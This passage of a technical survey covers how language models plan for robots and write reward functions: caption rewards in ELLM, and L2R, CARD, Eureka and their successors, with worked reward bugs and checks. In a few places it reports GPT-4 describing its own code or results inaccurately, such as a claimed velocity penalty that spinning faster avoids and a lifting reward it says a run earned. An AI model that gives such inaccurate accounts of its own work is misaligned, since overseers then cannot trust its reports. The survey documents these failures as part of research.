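Nottingham and colleagues trained BLINDER with a three-billion-parameter planner, then used its descriptions with the much larger GPT-3.5. On three of five new NetHack tasks, GPT-3.5 did better with these descriptions than with either full descriptions or summaries. With the smaller planner, BLINDER also beat descriptions that an expert had designed for each task on three of the five tasks. These three tasks all involved picking up an item and then using it to cross lava. Nottingham and colleagues suspect that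 BLINDER had an advantage because different facts matter before and after the agent picks up the item, whereas the expert's list of keywords stayed the same throughout. But BLINDER can only choose among facts that another program has already written down, so it cannot include an object that the program failed to detect.

### Planning around missing facts

An environment is partially observable when the observation leaves out facts that the decision depends on. A planner can explore until it has enough information, or act on a guess and correct it later. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these two strategies using Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In one of its text-only environments, the model has to collect a coin in a nine-room building. The model is told which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect.

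The cautious planner used only connections it had observed and extended its plan after each new room. The guessing planner filled in the missing connections, planned the whole route, and tried again whenever the simulator rejected a move. Both solved nearly every problem. When the coin was five or six rooms away, the cautious planner made 0.07 failed attempts per problem and called the model 6.6 times, while the guessing planner made 4.2 failed attempts and 5.2 calls. When given accurate statistics about the buildings, such as that room 2 lies east of room 1 in 86% of them, the guessing planner made only 2.9 failed attempts and 3.9 calls. Guessing is reasonable when a wrong move does no harm, but a robot that guesses wrong about what is behind a door may break something.

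In a variant, the models wrote a formal description of the building, and a conventional planning program computed the route from it. This made it possible to see what the models got wrong. With DeepSeek-Flash and the cautious strategy, 1.52 of the 1.59 failed attempts per problem happened because the model had copied the agent's old location into the new description. The simulator had reported every move correctly, so the information was lost when the model updated its own text. The same error caused nearly all the model's failures when it had a complete map from the start.

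The models also relied heavily on the statistics. Gemini-3-Flash contradicted known connections 0.47 times per problem without statistics and 0.79 times with them, sometimes by restoring a likely connection it had already observed to be absent. Huang, Cao and colleagues supplied only accurate statistics, so they did not measure how much harm false ones would do. General knowledge, such as that apples are kept in fridges, can mislead a model in the same way when a particular home is an exception.

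### What images add

A vision-language model (VLM) can plan directly from the camera image, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts to write down. This avoids losing the information that a list of named objects leaves out. The model can use an object that the detector has no label for, and it can recognize that the cup is in front of the apple without a template for "in front of".

Current models can control a robot this way, though not reliably. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a 22.5% success rate on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. It issued commands for the robot's hand from images, without training for the tasks. The best of the specially trained robot policies in the comparison reached 19.3%.

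Precision remains a problem when a model estimates positions from images. In experiments with Embo-Harness, a system that Qin and colleagues also describe, a model's estimates of 3D positions had an average error of 14.1 cm with images of 224 × 126 pixels and 9.1 cm with images of 640 × 360. Each setting had only one run per task, but even the smaller error is more than twice the width of the 4 cm cube from the lifting task, so a gripper that relied on this estimate would often miss the cube. Some systems therefore go back to giving the model measured positions. In SOLVE, the model picks a point in the image, and a tool returns the point's measured position and the source of the depth estimate.

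An image also can't show anything outside the camera's view or hidden behind another object. Success on 20 simulated tasks rose from 30% to 65% when Embo-Harness used a camera on the robot's wrist as well as an external one. Other systems let the model zoom in, move the camera or push objects aside before it answers a question about the scene. These are actions, so the planner has to weigh what it might learn against the time and risk of moving.

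Memory goes out of date whether it is stored as images or text. Qin and colleagues identify this as a common weakness of navigation systems, which may send the robot to a place where it saw an object some time ago. Linking plans to actions also remains a problem. CaPtain-4B, a small VLM that controls a robot by writing Python code, achieved the desired result in 73.8% of trials, but its success rate fell to 67.5% when it also had to report that it had finished. So in some trials the robot had done the job, but the model did not recognize this or failed to say so.

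### Captions as rewards

A description of the agent's behavior can serve as a training signal if it is compared with a goal. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build ELLM, a system meant to teach an agent useful skills before it has a particular task. They tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where the agent can choose from 260 verb-noun combinations, many of them nonsensical.

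At each step, a program describes the situation in words: what the agent sees, what it is facing and what it carries. Codex reads this and proposes goals, such as drinking water or attacking a cow. The agent acts, and a second program writes a caption of what it did. A sentence-embedding model E converts the caption c and each goal g to vectors, and the system computes their cosine similarity:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

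If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold T, the agent receives that similarity as its reward, and otherwise it receives 0. Suppose the goal is "chop tree" and T is 0.9. The agent earns a reward of 1 for the caption "chop tree", which has a similarity of 1, and nothing for "chop grass" if its similarity is 0.7. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode, so it can't keep collecting reward by chopping trees.

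ELLM agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent with exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked about nine. This is a good result for a system in which nobody wrote a reward for any particular skill, but the text limited what the agents could learn. The description listed kinds of objects but not their number or arrangement, so the training could not have taught agents to plant two plants in a row, a task Du and colleagues later gave them. Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agents received no reward for making a tool they needed to mine stone.

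About 65% of the proposed goals were sensible and achievable, 14% did not suit the situation, 16% went against common sense and 5% were impossible in the game. Goals that did not suit the situation produced only 1% of the rewards, presumably because the agent could rarely carry them out. But goals that went against common sense produced 32%, twice their share of the proposals.

### What a wrong caption does to learning

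In these experiments the captions came from the simulator's own records, so they were always accurate. A physical robot would need a model to caption images from its camera, and such a model sometimes misses a success, so the agent gets no reward (a false negative), or reports one that didn't happen, so the agent gets a reward it didn't earn (a false positive). For example, if the arm tips the cube onto its edge and the caption is "the arm lifts the cube", the agent receives a reward for tipping.

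Early in training, false positives matter more than missed successes because failures are so much more common. Suppose the arm lifts the cube in one of every 1,000 attempts. A captioner that misses half of all lifts but never reports a false one produces one reward per 2,000 attempts. A captioner that recognizes every lift but also reports a lift in 5% of failures produces about 50 false rewards for each true one. If these errors are random, the agent can still learn from enough attempts, since a real lift earns a reward far more often than a failure does. But if the captioner reports a lift every time the cube tips, further training teaches the agent to tip the cube.

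False positives also do more harm than false negatives in experiments. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) deliberately flipped a share of the rewards and found that turning failures into successes slowed learning much more than turning successes into failures. The learning method also reused failed attempts by treating whatever the agent had reached as the goal, which may have reduced the harm from missing rewards. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that, in the game Montezuma's Revenge, false positives were more harmful than giving the agent no reward for following instructions, which is equivalent to missing every success. It also found that VLM-based reward models gave high scores even after the instruction or the recorded behavior had been altered so that the two no longer matched.

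Du and colleagues trained a captioner on about 1,750 human and synthetic descriptions and used it in place of the simulator's records. It recognized most successes but had a rather high rate of false positives. The agents performed worse with it but still learned relatively well. This test was milder than a real deployment because the captioner ran only when the simulator confirmed that the agent's action had succeeded, so it could confuse one achievement with another but could not produce a false caption when nothing had happened.

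Raising the threshold T prevents some false positives but also withholds the reward from some real successes, which is usually a good tradeoff. It does not prevent false positives caused by an incorrect caption that matches the goal word for word.

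## Making reward code run and teach the right task

SayCan and the other planners can only choose among skills the robot already has. A language model that writes rewards avoids this limit because the reward describes the desired result and an optimizer finds the motor commands. This works only if the reward code runs and the behavior that earns the most reward is the intended one.

### Leaving the motor commands to an optimizer

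*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for dividing the work this way. Motor commands differ from robot to robot and rarely appear in the text that language models learn from. People also tend to phrase instructions as outcomes, such as standing up, rather than as torques on a hip motor. A reward also describes an outcome, so a model can translate an instruction into a reward more easily than into motor commands.

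In their system, often abbreviated L2R, GPT-4 builds the reward from terms that people have defined in advance:

R = −(w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + …)

Each r is the difference between some quantity and its target, and each weight w sets how much that difference matters. If a four-legged robot has to stand upright on its hind legs, two of the terms might be

R = −1.0 (h − 0.65)² − 0.6 (p − 1.57)²

where h is the height of the torso in metres and p its upward tilt in radians. On all fours, with h = 0.3 and p = 0, the robot gets about −1.60. Upright, it gets 0, the maximum. Yu and colleagues chose default weights that give the terms similar magnitudes. The code GPT-4 writes sets the targets, and it can switch off a term by setting its weight to zero.

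GPT-4 first acts as a "motion descriptor", filling in a template with blanks for things like torso height, direction and the lift of each foot. The first prompt includes basic facts about the robot, such as its torso height of about 0.65 m when it stands on two legs. GPT-4 then acts as a "reward coder", converting the completed description into calls to a short list of functions. The second prompt contains descriptions of the functions, one sample answer and an instruction not to invent new functions.

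The controller MuJoCo MPC finds the movements by model predictive control. It simulates sequences of actions over a short horizon, looks for the one with the highest total reward, and sends the robot the current action from that sequence. Then it plans again from the robot's new state. There is no policy to train, so a user can watch the result immediately and correct it. One user asked the robot for a moonwalk, saw that the movement was wrong, and explained that the robot should walk backward while its feet swing as if it were moving forward.

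Yu and colleagues tested L2R on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards, and the controller ran each one 50 times. L2R reliably solved 90% of the tasks. Code-as-Policies, in which the model writes programs that call ready-made skills, solved 50%. Code-as-Policies did well on tasks close to its skills, such as touching an object, but the arm's only skills were moving the palm to a position, opening the hand and closing it. A richer set of skills would probably have narrowed the gap.

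The motion descriptor also made a clear difference. When GPT-4 wrote code directly from "turn on the faucet", one printed answer rewarded only the faucet being open, so nothing drew the hand towards the handle. With the descriptor, the code also rewarded a short distance between palm and handle. The template may explain part of this improvement, because GPT-4 has to fill in its first line, which states what the palm should move close to.

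### Fixed terms or free-form code

Each L2R reward uses the same formula at every moment, so it cannot express "first open the drawer, then put the apple in". In the demonstration of this task, a person gave four separate instructions and GPT-4 wrote a new reward after each. Free-form code can switch the reward between steps with if-statements, which the experts' rewards needed for the harder manipulation tasks.

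The fixed terms also limit which objects a reward can describe. Xie and colleagues adapted L2R's prompt for comparison with Text2Reward and could apply it effectively to only two of six ManiSkill2 tasks. It failed on objects such as a swivel chair, which the simulator represents as a point cloud, because L2R's distance term needs a single point for each object. If that point is in the middle of the seat and the robot's hands touch the backrest 30 cm away, the measured distance is still 30 cm, and the robot can reduce it only by moving its hands away from where it should push. Text2Reward's code uses the nearest point of the cloud instead, so the distance is zero on contact.

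This comparison isn't entirely fair to L2R, because Xie and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning instead of using the predictive controller for which Yu and colleagues had designed the rewards. A programmer could also add a term for the distance to the nearest surface. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave L2R the components of the experts' own rewards as its terms, so they expected it to perform about as well as those rewards. A restricted reward can therefore be as good as its terms, but a person has to write them for every new kind of robot or object.

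Restricting reward functions to fixed terms, as L2R does, leaves less room for mistakes than free-form code like Text2Reward's. Sun and colleagues found that 6% of L2R's programs failed to run, compared with 48% of Text2Reward's. Fixed terms suit one robot with a stable set of tasks. Free-form code is more useful for unfamiliar tasks but needs more testing.

### What each test can miss

Actionable code has to meet six requirements. The cheap checks come first, and each leaves some errors for the next.

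| Requirement | Check | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Python's parser | Undefined names, wrong shapes |
| It runs with the right shapes | One simulator step | Faults in branches that the first step skips |
| Its variables exist | The same step, or a list of permitted names | A real variable with a different meaning |
| It reads them correctly | Constructed states with known answers | Situations that nobody constructed |
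| It scores success above failure | Recorded runs of both kinds | Kinds of failure missing from the recordings |
| A learner can follow it | Each term's values under an untrained policy, then a short training run | Problems that appear only later in training |

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a typical version of the first three checks. The code must parse, define a function with the expected inputs and outputs, and contain no forbidden symbols. It must then run for one simulator step within 60 seconds and return finite numbers in the right shape.

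Testing the code for a single step can miss many errors. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. If a misspelled variable sits under "if the gripper holds the cube", the program runs until the first successful grasp, perhaps an hour into training, and then crashes. Mismatched array shapes can also produce wrong rewards without raising an error. If the simulator runs 1,000 copies of the scene and the code subtracts a column of 1,000 heights from a row of 1,000 targets, Python's numerical libraries produce a table of a million differences. If the code then averages each row, it returns 1,000 numbers as expected, but each robot's reward now depends on the targets of all the others.

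Some reward calculations fail only on certain inputs. GPT-4's chair reward computes the chair's tilt with an arccosine, which is undefined for inputs above 1. When the chair is upright, rounding can push the input slightly above 1, and the reward becomes "not a number". The experts' reward for the same task contains the same calculation.

### Errors that stop the program

Xie and colleagues inspected 200 Text2Reward programs and found that 23 failed. Fifteen of these misused or invented attributes, as described earlier, six had syntax errors or mismatched shapes, and two imported a function from the wrong package. The other 177 count as correct only because they ran. By that standard, a reward that aims 2 cm too low, like the one GPT-4 wrote for lifting the cube, would also count as correct.

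Text2Reward runs each new program and returns any error message to GPT-4, which revises the code until it runs. Xie and colleagues report that this cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. Returning the error message works well because it usually identifies the faulty line and the reason it failed.

However, a repaired program may no longer express the same reward. If the faulty line computes the lifting term, deleting it makes the program run but leaves a reward for just touching the cube. Sun and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work. Their own system, CARD, discards a program that fails and asks the model for a new one, up to ten times. Eureka writes 16 programs in parallel, so at least one is likely to run.

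Sun and colleagues measured error rates of 12% for CARD, 17% for Eureka and 48% for Text2Reward. Xie and colleagues had reported only 10% for Text2Reward. Sun and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, and many of the failures came from undefined variables or from code that ignored the required template. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the gap, since the rate was 47% on ManiSkill2 alone. CARD's rate seems to rest on a small sample. Its rates for individual tasks, such as 57% for opening a cabinet drawer and 0% for eight of the twelve tasks, are consistent with three working programs per task plus a few failures.

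Errors that stop the program seem to matter less with recent models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says that checks for coding errors are particularly useful with weaker models. In its worked example, all eight rewards that Claude Opus 5 wrote for pressing a button passed these checks, but the policies trained on them succeeded in anywhere from 0% to 89% of trials. *RLAR* (2026) reports that 112 of 118 generated reward programs (94.9%) ran on the first try, but these rewards train language models, which involves no coordinate frames or contact forces.

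### Variables that exist but mean something else

Reward code that misuses an existing variable produces no error message. The most direct test is to put the simulator in a state where the correct output is obvious and check what the code returns.

*RoMA* (2026) applies this test to generated programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task. Each program must return "false" for the starting state, "true" for a constructed goal state, and "false" for every constructed near miss, such as a half-finished task or an object that hasn't come to rest. Of the test reports, 12.9% showed a fault, and 20.1% of the environments needed revision as a result. Of the environments the system accepted, 99.9% met all three conditions, but about 14% had no near misses and so met the third condition automatically.

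*SEES* (2026) compares success checks written by GPT-5.6-Sol with the official checks for 18 simulated kitchen tasks. On 900 recorded runs, the two agreed about 97.8% of individual moments and 95.9% of whole runs. They agreed about every run on 13 tasks, so all of the disagreements, about 37 runs, came from the other five, where GPT-5.6-Sol's checks were wrong about roughly one run in seven. The recorded runs came from a policy that had not yet trained on these checks. Training on them could make the errors more frequent, because rewarding a policy with a faulty check pushes it toward the situations in which the check is wrong.

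Both systems deal with sparse rewards, where the right answer is yes or no. For a dense reward, nobody can say exactly what number a half-closed gripper should get, but people can much more easily say which of two runs should score higher.

### Ranking success above failure

CARD uses this idea to screen revised rewards before it trains on them. The method, trajectory preference evaluation, takes stored runs from earlier rounds and recomputes their rewards with the new code. For each run it divides the total reward by the number of steps. Under the formal definition, a reward is "order-preserving" if

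lowest average among successful runs > highest average among failed runs.

CARD requires a reward function to score successful runs higher than failed ones in more than 80% of comparisons. If the function fails this test, CARD skips training and prompts GPT-4 to revise it using the comparison.

Sun and colleagues print the results for two successive rewards for lifting a cube:

| Reward | Run | Steps | Total reward | Average per step |
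|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | Success | 104 | −170.1 | −1.64 |
| First revision | Failure | 200 | −33.4 | −0.17 |
| Second revision | Success | 104 | −85.0 | −0.82 |
| Second revision | Failure | 200 | −15.4 | −0.08 |

Both revisions score the failure higher, so CARD rejected both without spending any time on training.

The check itself may also have been faulty. For the second revision, GPT-4 halved the penalties for distance and large actions, raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10, and left the reward for gripping unchanged. The successful run's total fell by half, to the last printed digit. This could happen only if the run earned nothing for gripping or lifting under either version, but the run raised the cube and should have earned something for lifting. Perhaps the check read the cube's position from the simulator's current state instead of the recording. GPT-4 did not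 point out the discrepancy, and wrote in its reply that the successful run had received the lifting reward in its last steps.

CARD compares average reward per step because episodes usually end at success, so failed runs last longer and can collect more reward in total. But the learner maximizes the total. Suppose successful runs last 100 steps and average 1.2 per step, while failed runs last 200 steps and average 0.9. The reward function passes CARD's check, but without discounting, a failed run earns 180 and a successful run only 120.

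The check also needs examples of success. CARD has none before the first round of training, so it always trains on the first reward. In the benchmark experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the check used Meta-World's success flag and passed every reward in environments without one. A related check in the same experiments tested whether each reward scored an expert's run higher than a random policy's. It rejected none of about 600 candidates. Almost any sensible reward scores an expert above random movement, so this is too easy a test to separate good rewards from bad ones.

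Scoring failures that the policy is likely to produce is a harder test of a reward. *CriticHack* (2026) describes such a test for rewards computed from images. It runs the initial policy 120 to 512 times, compared with 5,040 attempts for a full training run in the same studies. It then scores every run and flags the reward if runs in which the robot handled the wrong object score higher on average than competing runs. The procedure doesn't require images, so it could also test reward code.

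### A signal the learner can follow

A reward can read every variable correctly and still teach the wrong behavior. CARD's first reward for lifting the cube gave 0.5 for each step in which the gripper held the cube and another 1 once the cube reached the goal height, minus small penalties for distance and large actions. In an evaluation after 192,000 training steps, the policy earned an average of 77.25 per episode for gripping, which means it held the cube for about 155 of 200 steps, but it earned nothing for lifting and never succeeded.

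The reward stayed constant between the table and the goal height, so the arm gained nothing by raising the cube part of the way. The reward may even have discouraged finishing. With the discount factor of 0.85 that Sun and colleagues used for this task, gripping the cube indefinitely is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.85), or about 3.3, while the final step is worth only 1.5 if the episode ends as soon as the arm succeeds. GPT-4's next version made the lifting reward proportional to height.

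CARD helps the model find such faults by recording each reward term separately. Its prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or removing a term that hardly changes during training, on the grounds that the agent cannot optimize it as written. A designer can also look for constant terms before training by running an untrained policy for a few episodes. A constant term may be correct, since a success bonus should stay at zero until the robot succeeds, but a bonus that an untrained policy receives at every step is much more suspicious.

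### A bug that runs without an error

Take the earlier case of a simulator that measures height from the floor, now with a table 0.8 m high. The instruction is to lift the cube at least 20 cm above the table, and the model writes:

```
height = cube_pos[:, 2]            # height above the table
reach  = 1 - tanh(10 * distance)   # hand to cube
bonus  = 5.0 * (height > 0.20)
reward = reach + bonus
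```

The comment is wrong, so the resting cube, with its centre at 0.82 m, already earns the lifting bonus.

| Situation | Intended reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cube on the table, hand 30 cm away | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Cube on the table, hand gripping it | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Cube held 25 cm above the table | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cube on the floor, hand 80 cm away | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reward function encourages the arm to grip the cube and to avoid knocking it off the table, but it doesn't reward lifting the cube. The code parses, every variable exists, and one simulator step returns finite numbers in the right shape. Execution feedback doesn't help either, because the code runs without producing an error message.

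A single evaluation on a constructed state exposes the bug. With the cube at rest on the table, the bonus should be 0, but the code returns 5. This check is the first of *RoMA*'s three conditions.

Whether CARD's comparison catches the bug depends on which failed runs CARD has stored. For example, a successful run might last 100 steps, with the arm spending 50 steps approaching the cube, at an average reaching reward of 0.4, and 50 steps holding it, at a reaching reward of 1. Including the bonus, this run averages 5.7 per step. A failed run in which the hand stays 30 cm from the cube averages 5.0, so the faulty reward passes the comparison. But a failed run that approaches in the same way and then grips the resting cube for 150 steps averages 5.85, so the reward fails. Comparing an expert with a random policy would almost certainly miss the bug, because a random policy rarely keeps its hand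 near the cube.

Recording each reward term separately would also expose the problem, because an untrained policy that cannot lift anything would receive the full bonus at nearly every step. Training a policy to the end would reveal it too, since the reward would climb close to its maximum while the success rate stayed at zero, but this would take much more compute.

The same misreading is less harmful in a proportional term. CARD's second revision gives a reward of 10 × (height − 0.02), which would be 8 for the resting cube and 10 for a cube 20 cm higher. Lifting the cube would still increase the reward, although receiving 8 per step for doing nothing could teach the arm to avoid ending the episode.

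The repair also has to be the right one. Of the three remedies in CARD's prompt, scaling the bonus down would leave it constant, and removing it would leave only a reward for reaching. The model has to rewrite the term to subtract the table's height, which requires information about where the simulator measures height from.

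## Improving rewards by training policies and revising the code

A reward function can pass every check described so far and still fail to train a policy that can do the task. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) tests each candidate by training a policy on it, then gives the training results to the language model that writes the next candidates. Most later methods keep this loop but change one part of it, and their papers report gains over Eureka.

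### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka takes three inputs: a description of the task, the part of the environment code that assembles the observations, and a fitness function. For a humanoid that has to run, the fitness is its forward progress. For most tasks with two robot hands, it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka can ask for a policy's fitness score, and the rest is a short loop:

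```
best = none
prompt = instructions + task + environment code
repeat 5 times:
    write 16 reward programs from the prompt
    train one policy on each program that runs
    score every policy with the fitness function
    winner = this round's reward with the highest score
    if winner beats best: best = winner
    prompt = instructions + task + environment code
             + winner + winner's training statistics
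return best
```

Even if half of all programs crashed, the chance that all 16 in a round would crash would be only 1 in 65,536. The policies train in parallel on graphics processors, and one search takes less than a day on a machine with eight A100 chips. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, or up to 400 training runs (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 programs).

A fitness score shows which reward worked best but not why. Eureka therefore requires each program to return every term of the reward as well as the total. It records the terms at regular points in training, along with fitness and episode length, and puts these numbers in the next prompt. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection. The prompt also explains how to use the numbers. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If one term is much larger than the others, it should rescale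 that term. If a term hardly changes, it should rescale, rewrite or drop it, as in CARD.

### One reward through a revision

Ma and colleagues print a search for a reward that makes the humanoid run. An early version contained a tracking term that was 0 throughout training, so GPT-4 removed it and wrote

r = exp(v) + exp(h)

where v is the forward speed and h the height of the torso. Eureka trained a policy on this reward and returned ten readings of each quantity. Four of them are enough to show the pattern:

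| Quantity | 1st reading | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Height term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Fitness | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Episode length (steps) | 32 | 124 | 135 | 136 |

GPT-4 responded that the height term had little impact because its values were almost identical throughout. It then wrote

r = exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(‖a‖/5)

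where ‖a‖ is the size of the action, so the last term penalizes effort. The best fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The new divisors change the balance between the speed and height terms. At a speed of 5 m/s and a torso height of 1.2 m, a small increase in speed raised the reward about 45 times as much as an equal increase in height before the revision, and about five times as much after it. The revision was meant to strengthen the height term, but GPT-4 made that term about 30 times less sensitive. The height term gained relative influence only because GPT-4 weakened the speed term even more, by a factor of over 270.

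In another printed revision, for a robot hand that turns an object to a series of target orientations, GPT-4's code does not match its explanation. GPT-4 said it had added a penalty for large angular velocities. The penalty is 0 up to a rotation speed of 5 and exp(−10(ω − 5)) at any speed ω above that. It therefore falls from nearly 1 just above the threshold to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and practically 0 at 6, so the agent can avoid it by spinning the object faster. The score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43 successes in a row, so a higher score after a revision is not evidence that the model's reason for the revision was correct. Some of this gain may also be luck, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate and the second score belongs to the best of up to 16 candidates.

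### Eureka against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks come from the Isaac Gym simulator and range from balancing a pole to running. The other 20 come from the Bi-DexHands benchmark, in which two five-fingered hands perform tasks such as pouring from a kettle or opening scissors. The researchers who designed the tasks also wrote the reference rewards.

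Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming the experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure (24 of 29) includes ties. The average improvement was 52%. L2R, which builds rewards from fixed terms, did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on those with many variables, even though Ma and colleagues had taken most of its terms from the experts' rewards.

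The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which favours the experts. But Eureka chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that decided the comparison, which favours Eureka. Eureka's advantage also depends on the language model and the number of training runs. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, ran Eureka with DeepSeek-V3 and far fewer training runs, it averaged 46.6% success on the two-handed tasks, against 45.9% for the experts' rewards.

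Ma and colleagues also removed parts of Eureka to see what each contributed. When the prompt reported only the fitness, without the value of each reward term, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger on tasks with many variables. Writing 32 rewards in a single round gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so revising the code helped even with the same number of attempts. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, Eureka did worse but still matched or beat the experts on most Isaac tasks.

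Eureka can also start from a reward function written by a person. The expert reward for the kettle task led to success in 11% of trials, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. The expert's code gave a bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket, but only when the five fingers of each hand were within a combined distance of 0.7 of their handle. In the printed statistics, this distance averaged 0.88 for the left hand during training, so the agent probably seldom received the bonus, which may explain the low success rate. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at picking the relevant variables and less good at combining them into a reward.

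### Where the search goes wrong

Eureka searches greedily, building each round only on the best reward from the previous one. It discards the second-best reward, even if that reward contained one excellent term. The prompt also includes almost nothing from the rounds before that. If the third round's best reward is worse than the second's, the fourth round still starts from the third's, and Eureka keeps the better reward only as a candidate for the final answer.

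Yang and colleagues found that Eureka's performance got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac tasks. In 75% of these cases, the model had changed only numbers in the reward function, such as the weights on its terms. On the humanoid task, the model went back and forth between a few sets of numbers without making progress.

The feedback is entirely numerical, so a humanoid that runs fast with flailing arms looks the same as one that runs well. Later systems add video or human comments. Auto MC-Reward, which designs rewards for the computer game Minecraft, takes a different approach. According to Cardenoso and Caarls, one component writes the reward, a second checks it, and a third analyzes recordings of the agent's play to give advice for the next revision.

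Eureka also can't start without a fitness function, which someone has to write and which may be wrong. It needs a full training run for every candidate reward function, even those that differ only in a comment or a variable name.

### Keeping more than one good reward

REvolve keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one. The model produces new rewards by changing one or combining several. The original version relies on people's judgments of the resulting behavior, but other researchers have tested an automatic version that uses the fitness score instead.

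*R2E* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) also keeps several rewards but gives the model a different role for each kind of revision. In the first round, the model writes 16 rewards freely, and the system, R²E, stores the best five in a pool. In later rounds, the system prompts the model as an "Explorer" to write reward terms unlike those in the pool, as a "Guardian" to make cautious repairs to the best reward, or as an "Evolver" to combine two good ones. The second round assigns 12 of the 16 candidates to the Explorer and two to each of the other roles. By the fifth round, the Explorer has none and the others have eight each. A new reward enters the pool only if it beats the worst one there, so a bad round cannot push out better rewards.

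The roles produce different rewards. When a robot hand had to reorient an object, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and varied little. Exploration helped on a task where two hands lift a pot. All of the first round's rewards scored zero. An Explorer reward was the first to work, and the other two roles then improved on it.

The pool works best when it is small. The four-legged Ant robot scored 7.26 with a pool of five rewards but 3.84 with 16, probably because the model used mediocre rewards as starting points more often with the larger pool. Chang and colleagues tested the pool sizes on tasks that are also part of their main results, so some of R²E's lead may come from tuning.

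### Searching a tree of revisions

A pool keeps good rewards but not the sequence of changes that produced them. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the whole history as a tree. Each node holds a design idea, the reward code, its fitness and its training statistics, and each branch is a series of revisions. The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play board games.

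At each step, RF-Agent has to decide which reward to revise next. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

Q + λ (√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + s).

Q is the quality of the child and its descendants, scaled between 0 and 1. N counts the visits to the parent and n the visits to the child, so the square root is large for children the search has rarely visited. The number s comes from the model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate helps early on, when every fitness score may be zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

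Suppose that after ten visits to a parent, one child has a quality of 0.8 and nine visits, and another has a quality of 0.6 and one visit. If we leave out s, they score 1.16 and 1.69 with λ = 0.5, so RF-Agent tries the less-visited child. With λ = 0.05, they score 0.84 and 0.71, so it chooses the child with the higher quality.

RF-Agent then prompts the model for one of five kinds of revision. The model can change the terms, change only their weights, borrow terms from one of the best rewards, reason about the series of changes that led to the current reward, or write something unlike the rewards on other branches. When Gao and colleagues replaced all five with one general instruction, performance fell considerably.

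In a comparison on seven Isaac tasks with 80 candidates per method, RF-Agent had its largest lead when it used a weak model. Gao and colleagues report human-normalized scores, where 0 is the result of training on the fitness function itself and 1 is the result of training on the experts' reward. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70, compared with 0.67 for the automatic version of REvolve and 0.63 for Eureka. With GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68, 2.03 and 2.00. A careful search can therefore make up for some of the model's weakness, but it still takes a lot of compute because RF-Agent trains a policy for every node.

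### Tuning the weights separately

If a language model keeps changing the numbers in a reward function without making progress, another program can choose them. Faust and colleagues' earlier AutoRL searched for the weights of terms that people had written. R\* (2025) and URDP apply this idea to terms written by a language model. R\* recombines parts of reward programs according to their syntax and separately uses preferences to tune the parameters.

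URDP, the system that Yang and colleagues developed, works in two nested loops. In the outer loop, the model writes several rewards, and URDP measures how unusual each term is:

U = 1 − (number of rewards that contain a similar term) / (number of rewards).

If 12 of 16 rewards contain a term for the distance from hand to cube, that term's U is 0.25. A term in only one of them has a U of 0.94. URDP discards rewards that have the same terms as another, since training on both would waste a run. It uses more runs for rewards with unusual terms, often ones that human designers have not used.

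URDP's inner loop sets the weights by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far and their fitness scores. The model estimates the fitness of untried weights and the uncertainty of each estimate, and the optimizer picks the weights with the largest expected improvement. URDP then trains a policy with those weights, adds the result to the data and repeats. A language model that is given only the last reward cannot use earlier results like this.

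Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives the number of training runs each system needed to reach its best reward, and its score when both systems had the same number of runs. The Isaac scores are human-normalized and the others are success rates.

| Benchmark | Runs, Eureka | Runs, URDP | Score, Eureka | Score, URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
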